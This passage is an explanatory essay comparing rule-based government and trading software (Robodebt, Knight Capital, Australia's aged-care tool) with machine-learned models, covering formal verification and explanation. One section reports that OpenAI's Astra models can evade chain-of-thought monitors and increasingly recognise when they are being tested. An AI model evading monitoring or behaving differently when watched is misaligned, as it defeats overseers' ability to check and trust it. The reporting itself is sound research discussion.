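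Colorado's cancer rule was wrong even when read alone, because its limits had no basis in law. Vague wording therefore doesn't explain the error, though it partly explains why the three Australian coders translated the same copyright law differently. The error also didn't come from undecidability, a check that would take too long, or interactions between rules. Some of the other 900 rules may have gone wrong only in combination, but Citron's examples are single rules that contradict the law.

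Rules in software can also become wrong when the law changes and nobody updates them. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* describes how a 2022 change to Australian law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the unemployment payments of people who had missed their obligations. Nobody added this step to the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that officials didn't consider whether to cancel the payments either. People had wrongly assumed that those drafting the law knew how the software worked.

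The mistake went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers came across it while advising on something else. The department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. The program worked exactly as intended and would have passed a test against its original specification.

### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Australian welfare recipients have to report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records show only how much an employer paid someone over a year, or over another period the employer reported. Between 2015 and 2019, a government scheme known as Robodebt used these records to look for people who had received too much welfare. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

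A hypothetical benefit pays $550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above $100. Mia works for half the year at $2,000 a fortnight, earning $26,000, and claims nothing while she is working. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives the full $550. Averaging her earnings over the year gives $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight, so each payment should apparently have been $550 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $100.

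| Mia's 13 fortnights on the benefit | Her actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Payment due per fortnight | $550 | $100 |
| Payment due in total | $7,150 | $1,300 |
| Apparent debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Mia owes nothing, but the scheme would have calculated a debt of $5,850. Averaging would have been correct if she had earned the same $26,000 evenly over the year. Tests that covered only people with steady jobs would therefore have missed the error. Casual workers and students, who often need benefits for part of a year, were fully exposed to it.

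Before Robodebt, staff usually asked employers for missing payslips. Robodebt left recipients to disprove their averaged income, sometimes with payslips that were years old. iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* notes that Robodebt automated every step from matching the data to issuing the debt notice.

The law required evidence of a person's earnings in each fortnight, which an average doesn't provide. The 2023 *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging wasn't consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to the Cabinet didn't mention that the law would need to change. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The department didn't appeal, and because decisions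 at that level were private and not binding in other cases, it kept using the method.

The Australian government stopped relying on income averages in its Robodebt scheme in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court. The same court later found that the government had unlawfully demanded about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It calculated that the scheme and a manual programme that preceded it saved $406 million but cost $971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of about $565 million. The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported on its investigation in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

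Robodebt's central rule is a single division, so no theorem prevented people from understanding it, and its effect on Mia was easy to predict. A correct calculation would have required more payslips, but not more computing. The scheme is a strong counterexample to the idea that people stay in control of a system if they can read its rules. Officials could foresee the results, had legal advice that the method was unlawful, and could have stopped the scheme at any time during its four years. The people who got the letters had good reason to object, but they often didn't know that averaging had produced the debt.

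### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital had every incentive to stop its program quickly, because the money was its own. Knight was an American trading firm whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the software started sending orders that nobody wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The market regulator, the SEC, set out the causes in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*:

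1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, programmers moved the part of the code that counted how many shares an order had already obtained. They didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In 2012, they wrote code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old.
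4. In late July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked his work.
5. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server, where the flag still switched on Power Peg.

The error was so expensive because Power Peg did not receive a count of the shares already bought. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the program buys them 100 at a time. Normally it adds up its purchases and stops after the tenth. If the total never reaches Power Peg, the count stays at zero and the program keeps sending orders until someone intervenes. Knight's software made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each order.

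Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't set up these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began and staff saw that something was wrong, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made things worse, because those servers then also ran Power Peg whenever they received an order with the flag.

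Whether Power Peg would ever stop is a halting question, and it was easy to answer. The loop could end only when the count reached the size of the order, and the count no longer changed. The halting theorem did not prevent an engineer from working this out for this one program, but no engineer had a reason to read code that had been idle for nine years.

Of these cases, Knight comes closest to emergent behaviour. Moving the count did no harm while Power Peg was idle, and reusing a flag is safe if the old code has been removed. A reviewer who looked at each change separately could have approved them all. But a search for every use of the flag would have exposed the connection without any simulation, so the failure doesn't meet Bedau's stricter definition.

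A cruder control, an automatic stop like the pause that halted the Flash Crash, would have limited the damage before anyone understood the cause. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block trades. The firm ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares and owing another $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning, together more than 3,000 times the limit. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate safeguards.

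### An aged-care tool that assessors may not overrule

An appeals officer could award Ada the heating supplement without knowing anything about its rules, but Australian aged-care assessors have no such power. Since November 2025, the Support at Home programme has paid for help that lets older people stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, the tool uses a "rules-based algorithm" to set the funding level. A second algorithm determines how urgent the case is.

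The law doesn't let the assessor replace either result, even if she thinks it is wrong. Officials told a Senate hearing that the decision to remove this power was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Senator David Pocock asked them what the assessors were for.

Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that applicants are placed at one of eight levels, worth between about $10,700 and $78,100 a year in Australian dollars, and that a result one level too low can cost someone between $5,300 and $20,000 a year. Ideally, the designers would have followed a large number of older people to find out which services they needed and whether those services worked, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used people's answers to estimate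 how much support they would need.

The tool combines 11 separate questionnaires, each of which produces some wrong scores. If each gave a wrong score to only 2% of people, independently of the others, about 20% of applicants would have at least one wrong score (1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20). Many of these errors would be too small to change the funding level, and some would cancel out, but nobody can tell how many matter without a study of results.

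### The argument for consistency

The government had reasons for taking the decision away from assessors. Two assessors may disagree about how much help the same person needs, so her funding could depend on who visits her. The health department argues that a standard method shares out limited funding consistently and fairly. An assessor facing a worried family also has good reason to choose the higher level, and when the budget is limited, that leaves less for people still waiting.

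Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, also credits the reforms with cutting the wait for an assessment. HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026) quotes him as saying the tool "is doing a good job" and reports his claim that waits fell from up to ten months to consistently less than one month. This compares the longest old waits with typical new ones. The Audit Office gives an average of 53.5 days for people waiting in October 2025, just before Support at Home began, so the typical improvement was probably much smaller than his figures suggest. Faster assessments also don't require a ban on overriding the result.

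The assessments are only partly consistent. The algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but people collect those answers, and two assessors may record the same person's difficulty with stairs differently. The department accepts that assessors affect the outcome. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticises the department for forbidding assessors to correct wrong results and then holding them responsible for those results. Consistent results can also be wrong, since a rule could make the same mistake about everyone with dementia.

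### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) had already argued that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. On 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman published the results of its investigation into the aged-care tool. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman concluded the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman found that public information didn't adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result, and that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box".

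The inner workings of learned models can baffle even their makers. The funding algorithm's rules were explicit, but the department had them and the public didn't. A rule-based system can therefore be opaque for a reason unrelated to its size or logic, and publication can remove that kind of opacity. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report appeared. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results.

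The department defended its preparations by citing 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This is the same problem maintainers have with amendments, because a test of the old version is evidence about the new one only where the changes made no difference. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials admitted they hadn't consulted anyone on the final version.

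The department seems to have had a poor grasp of the law as well as the software. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, as saying that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, and might still not. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department also failed to check whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Until someone checks, the case for letting assessors override the tool is weaker.

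The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically right or find out how often they were wrong, but it did hear from people who thought theirs were wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* mentions a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. Cases like hers show how a bad result can affect someone, but not how common bad results are. The number of people who asked for a review, about 800 some months after the launch, doesn't show that either. Some of them may have had the right level, and others with the wrong one may never have asked because nobody told them how the tool had reached it.

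Undecidability and intractability don't appear in any of these findings. The tool uses a person's answers to assign her to one of eight levels, which a computer can do almost instantly. An auditor checking every possible combination of answers might run into the doubling problem, but outsiders couldn't attempt this while the rules were secret. A fair question about emergence is how far the 11 questionnaires produce results that their designers didn't expect, but the clinical testing that could help answer it hasn't been done.

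### Plans to restore human judgement

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against an older person's best interests. The government has so far offered less. In July 2026 it announced a procedure for assessors to refer to the department any results they considered wrong, but Anderson doubted this would be enough. In October it added a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

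A Senate committee went further in November with an interim report that made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let people intervene at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care.

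The committee's evidence covers many issues, but in limited depth. The terms of reference in the Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program* cover fees, prices and access, and they don't mention the algorithms. Letting every assessor override the tool could correct wrong decisions about people's needs, but several of these problems would remain. At the end of June, more than 106,000 people were waiting for a level of help that the system had already approved. Rae blames providers' limited capacity, which overrides wouldn't increase. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists waiting times, co-payments and rising prices alongside flaws in the tool.

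### Whether publishing the rules explains a decision

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain the process in plain language, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. The Ombudsman found that the health department had complied with neither recommendation. A European court case shows why the first recommendation includes a plain-language explanation as well as published rules.

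A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a bad risk. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

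The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose an aged-care formula adds up points and puts everyone with at least 60 in level 5, and Joan gets 57. A statistician can use the published formula to check the arithmetic or look for groups it treats badly. Joan gets more from learning that she would have reached level 5 if the assessor had recorded that she needs help to wash. She knows whether she needs that help, so she can tell at once whether to complain.

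Ben's letter failed a similar test because it didn't mention his income. This kind of explanation has to cover combinations of changes as well as single ones. With 30 yes-or-no answers, there are 30 single changes, 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. A computer can try them all quickly, but somebody still has to choose the few that are realistic and useful to the applicant.

Even a good explanation of one decision may not reveal a fault in the rule. If the government had told Mia in its letter that it had divided her annual pay by 26, she would have seen that the result was wrong for her, but probably not that the method was unlawful for everyone. Advocates and lawyers need the rules themselves to establish that a method is unlawful, as Citron's use of Colorado's release notes shows. Publishing the rules would not have helped Knight, which already had all of its own code.

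Companies often object that their rules are trade secrets. The Court held that this doesn't automatically justify withholding information. A company that claims secrecy has to give the information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

The Court also linked the right to an explanation to people's rights, under the same law, to contest certain fully automated decisions and have a human intervene. European law doesn't apply to Australian aged care, but the comparison shows that publication alone doesn't let a human intervene there. Joan could learn exactly why she is in level 4, and her assessor could agree that the answer about washing was right but that the level is too low for her. Under the law as it stood when the Senate committee reported, the assessor could not change the level.

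## Comparison with machine-learned models

The law that stopped Joan's assessor from raising her level would have done so even if a learned model had set that level, so this kind of failure doesn't show whether rules are better or worse than learned models. The inquiries count against the strong form of the claim that rules keep people in charge. The weak form, that people can understand and control rules better than they could a learned model, could still be true.

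### The argument from formal methods

Joosten and Montoya García go beyond the weak form. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can have substantial control over an automated decision only through formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what a program does.
2. Formal methods exist only for rule-based systems.
3. People can therefore have substantial control only over rule-based systems.

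In this comparison, rule-based systems are programs whose rules follow the logical structure of the task. Neural networks also follow rules in a sense, because the program that trains one contains instructions like "if the success rate is in this range, increase these weights". The comparison concerns decisions with serious consequences, such as fines that depend on tachograph software.

Even if both premises are true, the argument shows only that rules are necessary for control, not that they are sufficient. Anyone could have reasoned about Robodebt's division by 26 with mathematical precision, but that didn't protect people like Mia.

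An appeals officer can reverse a decision without proving anything, so the claim that control needs proofs is also too strong for override. The claim is more plausible for foresight and correction, which depend on every possible case. Even then, the proof for a system as small as the heating supplement can consist of running all eight test cases.

Joosten and Montoya García add that software shouldn't have discretionary powers at all, and that even a program proved correct runs on processors and other software that may have faults.

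In a footnote, they also concede that theory doesn't clearly favour rules. Someone could cite theorems that important questions about neural networks are undecidable, but the halting problem is undecidable for ordinary programs too. Their remaining argument is the practical one that engineers have many formal methods for ordinary programs and "only some tentative starts" for neural networks. They conclude that no theoretical framework yet exists for judging the intuition that rules allow more control.

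### Proving something about a neural network

A neural network computes its output in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a fixed number, then adds up the results and a constant. In the most common design, it passes on the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training sets the fixed numbers and constants, which are called parameters.

Some networks are small enough to check by hand. Take the three requirements from the satisfiability example: the applicant rents her home or has a disability, she does not rent or lives alone, and she has no disability or does not live alone. Let R, D and A stand for renting, having a disability and living alone, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three neurons can test the requirements:

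- max(0, 1 − R − D) is 1 if she neither rents nor has a disability.
- max(0, R − A) is 1 if she rents but does not live alone.
- max(0, D + A − 1) is 1 if she has a disability and lives alone.

Each neuron is 0 in all other cases. The network adds the three numbers, so its output is the number of requirements she fails.

Suppose we want to prove that nobody fails more than one. The best verification programs work out limits on what each neuron can produce, and split the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. Here a simple version of this method is enough:

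1. With nothing known about the applicant, each neuron could be 0 or 1, so the output could be as high as 3.
2. If R is 0, the second neuron is 0. If D is also 0, the third neuron is 0. If D is 1, the first neuron is 0. The output is at most 1 either way.
3. If R is 1, the first neuron is 0. If A is 0, the third neuron is also 0. If A is 1, the second neuron is 0. The output is again at most 1.

These four cases cover every applicant, so we have a formal proof about a neural network. Formal methods can therefore apply to neural networks as well as rules, though a useful network would have far more than three neurons.

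The number of cases can double with every split. Checking whether the output can ever be 0 also amounts to a satisfiability problem, because the output is 0 only for someone who meets all three requirements. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, so it is intractable in the worst case, like checking rules for conflicts.

### How large a network the tools can handle

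Researchers have held an annual contest for neural network verification tools since 2020. For each problem, a tool is given a network and a property, and must prove the property or find an input that violates it within a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (about 94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

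The 94% depends heavily on which problems people submitted. Some contributors removed problems that a basic method could solve, while others chose small networks so that the tools would have a chance of solving the problems. Outside the contest, the winning tool attempted 60,000 problems on six image classifiers and failed to settle about 5% of them within 1,000 seconds each.

The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. One set of problems used two vision transformers, which have the same basic design as today's language models. Their designers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification manageable, so they had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

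The contest also included 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. One property to check is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. When researchers first checked these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. The contest's time limit in 2026 was under two minutes per problem.

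Rule checkers are still more reliable. The main track of the SAT Competition requires a proof that a separate program can check, but this is a longer-term goal for the network contest. Eight of the 13 network tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-place tool gave 94 such answers. Ladner and colleagues also note that many tools analyze a network as if it used exact numbers, although it runs on rounded ones. As a result, the network can give a different output on another computer when an input is very close to a boundary.

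### Deciding what to prove

A verification tool needs an exact statement of what the network should do. For the collision networks, engineers can write one in terms of distances, angles and speeds. But nobody has a formal definition of what makes an image a picture of a stop sign. Researchers instead take one picture with a known label and try to prove that small changes to its pixels won't change the network's output. Such a proof doesn't cover a photograph of a different stop sign.

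Language is harder still. One set of contest problems is based on the requirement that a chatbot admit it is a machine when asked. The problems' designers collected questions such as "are you a robot?" and generated rephrasings of each. A separate learned model turned every sentence into a list of numbers, which became a point in 30-dimensional space. The designers drew the smallest box containing the points for each question's rephrasings, and the tools had to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

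A successful proof covers the infinitely many points inside a box, but a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside it. The proof also does not verify the conversion from sentences to numbers.

Rules don't remove this difficulty. Joosten and Montoya García imagine a speed limit of 35 km/h in industrial areas when it rains. A program can check a driver's location and speed exactly, but somebody has to decide whether drifting mist counts as rain. Colorado's programmers had a similar problem when they had to code every exemption in the law. But an auditor can compare coded rules with the statute, clause by clause. There is no such text for the stop sign. There is one for a benefits decision by a learned model, but its clauses don't correspond to parts of the network.

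### Which theorems apply to which systems

The simplest networks, called feed-forward networks, always halt because data passes once through a fixed number of layers. A collision network with 13,000 parameters, for example, stops after about 13,000 multiplications, whatever the input. But a program in a general rule language may run forever, and no method can determine in every case whether it will.

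Questions about all of a feed-forward network's possible outputs are often decidable too. In the common design, each neuron either passes its total on or outputs 0. Once we fix which neurons output 0, the network reduces to a formula that only multiplies inputs by constants and adds, and a program can check that formula. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a tool has to avoid checking most of them.

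Machine-learned models have this advantage only over rule bases with loops, since those without loops also always stop. Chatbots lack it because a chatbot feeds each word it writes back in as input and continues until it produces a stop signal. Operators therefore set a maximum length to make sure it finishes.

Machine-learned models also face limits that come from learning itself. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy separate theorems about formal systems, such as Rice's, from theorems about systems that learn from observations. The second group includes the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. A method does well on real problems because its assumptions happen to suit them.

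Suppose an agency trains a model on past decisions about the heating supplement, and none of them involved a pensioner with a low income and large savings. A model that pays Ada and a model that refuses her could fit the records equally well, so the records can't determine which is right. Rule writers can state what should happen to her. They may forget to, as the drafters of the driving-time regulation forgot the Sunday-night driver, but they can add a sentence to cover the case once someone notices the gap.

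These theorems concern different questions, so they don't establish a ranking between rule-based systems and learned models. Both kinds of limit can apply to a system that combines rules with a learned model.

### The shortest honest explanation

People who receive a decision usually want to know why. Computer scientists have compared how hard it is to compute a reason for different kinds of model. A *sufficient reason* is a set of the applicant's answers that guarantees the decision, whatever the other answers are. The smallest such set is usually the most informative, because it leaves out every answer that didn't matter.

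A log of the path through a decision tree always gives a sufficient reason, but it may include needless conditions. Consider this tree:

- Is the applicant 66 or older?
  - If yes: is her income below £250? If yes, pay. If no, refuse.
  - If no: does she have a disability?
    - If no, refuse.
    - If yes: is her income below £250? If yes, pay. If no, refuse.

Rosa is 70 and has an income of £300. Her path through the decision tree is "66 or older, income not below £250, refuse". But the tree refuses everyone with that income, whatever their age, so her income alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal. A letter that repeated the path would wrongly suggest that her age had counted against her.

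*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies questions like this for trees, linear models and neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs. A linear model adds up points. Suppose an agency gives a claim five points for a new bank account, three for a recent move, two for a late form and one for a missing phone number, and checks any claim that scores six or more. Omar's claim has all four features. To find the smallest sufficient reason for the check, we take the largest scores first. The bank account gives five points, so no single answer is enough. Adding the move brings the total to eight, so those two answers guarantee a check whatever the other two are.

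No such shortcut exists for trees, and the problem is even harder for networks. The table gives Barceló and colleagues' worst-case results for four questions.

| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of answers a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | As hard as proving that a satisfiability problem has no solution |
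| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Probably hard even for a program that could solve NP problems instantly |
| How many cases with these answers get a yes? | Polynomial time | As hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem | As hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem |

Trees do better than networks on all four questions, but neither trees nor linear models are best overall. The difficulty for trees is also less serious than it looks, because a program can quickly check whether a reason is sufficient. It can therefore go through Rosa's path and drop each unnecessary condition. The result may not be the smallest sufficient reason, but removing any remaining condition would make it insufficient. For a network, even one of these checks may be infeasible.

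Changing the question can reverse the order of difficulty. An auditor might ask whether the answers to a few questions on a form determine the decision for every possible applicant. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* proves that this is hard to check even for linear models, whose individual decisions are easy to explain.

### Most rule bases are not trees

The results in the column for trees do not apply to rules in general. In a decision list, for example, a rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva showed in 2021 that even finding a reason with no needless conditions is computationally hard for such lists. They also found that satisfiability solvers could do it very efficiently for the kinds of lists used in practice.

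Rules that use other rules' conclusions are at least as difficult. In the earlier eight-rule example, suppose the rule that pays anyone who meets all three requirements overrides the rule that refuses late applicants. Applying late is then a sufficient reason for refusal only if nobody can meet all three requirements. Checking a single reason therefore means proving that a satisfiability problem has no solution, and the same difficulty arises with a network.

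Barceló and colleagues show that a single neuron can compute "not" and another can compute "and", so a network can compute any combination of yes-or-no conditions. A loop-free rule base can therefore be converted into a network of similar size. It can also be converted into a decision tree, but the tree may need a separate branch for almost every combination of answers. These proofs show that trees have an advantage over networks, but not that large rule bases generally do.

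Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed worst cases and that most definitions of interpretability depend on people. A computer may take a second to find a reason that a person needs an hour to follow, and only experiments with readers can measure how long people take.

### Reading what a language model writes

Large language models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are far larger than the networks in the contest, so their developers examine them in other ways. One way is for a person or another program to check a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, for signs of deception or other harmful plans. Researchers call a model monitorable if such checks can reveal what it is doing.

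The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. In its safety overview, OpenAI accepted that Astra could evade the monitors under adversarial conditions. It added that the evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, that it had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

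Machine-learned models seem likely to become harder to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how much models can work out without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better initial training and some design changes increased how much models could work out unwritten, and later stages of training could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect it to decline as models become more capable. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor model was better than Astra at evading monitoring in some tests.

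Some design choices could make models even harder to understand. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation between one written word and the next. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

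A log of fired rules is more dependable than a chain of thought, which may leave out steps that affected the answer. The engine records each rule it fires, so if the log is working, any rule that lost Ada her money will be in it. MYCIN's logs showed the rules the program used, though not the medical reasons for them. For local understanding, this difference is good evidence for the weak form of the claim.

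Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network compute. Many of their findings concern a single input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to extend such findings to all inputs within a small distance of it. One test checked whether GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, would still predict the same next word. With a cautious safety margin, the method could confirm this for 20 of 50 samples at one distance. A smaller margin raised the number to 27, but margins that small had let through some wrong results. This is progress on a historically important model, but it is very far from knowing what a current model would do in all cases.

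### Testing and changing a learned model

How well people can predict a system's behaviour also depends on whether it behaves the same way in tests as in use. Zvi quotes OpenAI as finding more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested than it found for GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave later. Conventional software can do this too, as Volkswagen's engine software did when it detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. But people had to write that behaviour into the code, where an inspector with access could look for it.

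The evidence on correction is more mixed. *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, 2021) points out that people can update a learned model by adding data, without having to express new knowledge as symbols and rules. But it also describes *catastrophic interference*, in which a network abruptly forgets what it learned earlier when it learns something new.

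An official who wants to raise the savings limit from £16,000 to £20,000 can change one number in the heating supplement's rules. In a network that learned from past decisions, there may be no single parameter that holds the limit. She would have to retrain the network on new examples and look for unintended changes elsewhere. XCON's maintainers also had to look for side effects, but they could find the rule they wanted to change.

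### Rudin's alternative

Machine-learned models can also be designed to be interpretable. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of using black boxes and explaining them afterwards. She argued that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it.

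She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When the data consists of meaningful facts such as age and number of convictions, she found that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. One of her examples predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
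3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm derived this list from Florida data. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts used. A defendant can read the list in a minute and object that it counts his age and sex against him. He couldn't do this with COMPAS, because its formula was secret. Being able to read the list doesn't settle whether courts should use such predictions.

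The list has the form of a rule base, but no person decided that 20 should be the cut-off. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, expect all but the simplest rule-based AI to get its rules from machine learning. One technique combines parts of two rule sets and keeps the new sets that perform better. People can trace a decision through the resulting rules, but the rules don't reproduce anyone's reasoning and may be too detailed to follow. Reed and colleagues add that a system is effectively a black box to anyone entitled to an explanation who can't understand the system, even if its developers can.

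The main objection to Rudin is that people can't write explicit rules for some tasks. Leventi-Peetz and colleagues give the example of finding cancer in medical images. A radiologist can't list which combinations of pixels indicate a tumour, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to her. They warn that refusing every solution people can't fully understand would waste much of what AI can do. They cite a move in the board game Go by the program AlphaGo. The move seemed unintelligible at the time, but people later called it ingenious.

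The objection shows that handwritten rules can't replace every learned model, but Rudin doesn't ask for them. She and her colleagues have also built image classifiers that highlight the parts of a picture that resemble known examples. A doctor can judge whether the resemblance is real, although how the network measures it is still hard to inspect.

The objection has little force for benefits. Parliament has already stated who qualifies, so an agency doesn't need to discover the criteria from data. If a learned model disagreed with the statute, the model would be wrong, however accurate its other predictions were.

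### Human-written rules under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats some rule-based programs differently from learned models. It defines an AI system partly by the system's ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. An explanatory passage in the Act adds that the definition shouldn't cover systems that automatically carry out operations using rules defined entirely by people.

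This doesn't exclude all rule-based systems. Under the same passage, programs that infer from encoded knowledge count as AI, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines gave early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example. So MYCIN would probably be covered, but a program that only divided annual pay by 26 probably would not. The heating supplement is harder to place because people wrote all its rules, but its engine draws an intermediate conclusion, "pensioner", and uses it in another rule.

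The definition depends on how a program works, not on how much harm its mistakes could do. Robodebt was simple enough to fall outside it but still produced unlawful debts for hundreds of thousands of people. The right to an explanation under European data protection law, which the Court upheld against Dun & Bradstreet, depends instead on whether a decision is automated and seriously affects someone. It can therefore apply to handwritten rules as well as learned models.

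## Rule languages designed to be checked by machine

The heating supplement is easy to check because its rules have few conditions and no loops, but in an ordinary rule language the next maintainer could add a loop. Some languages prevent this by leaving out the features that make important questions undecidable, so a program can answer those questions for any rules written in them.

The drawback is that people can't write every rule they might want. For example, a language without recursion can't express a rule that links claimants through a chain of shared addresses of any length. An agency could still follow chains of up to three addresses by writing a separate rule for each length. To follow longer chains without limit, it would need ordinary code outside the rule base, which the checking tool wouldn't cover.

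### Cedar: access policies without loops

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what in an application, such as who may read a shared document. Each rule, called a policy, either permits or forbids certain requests (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). The engine refuses a request unless at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

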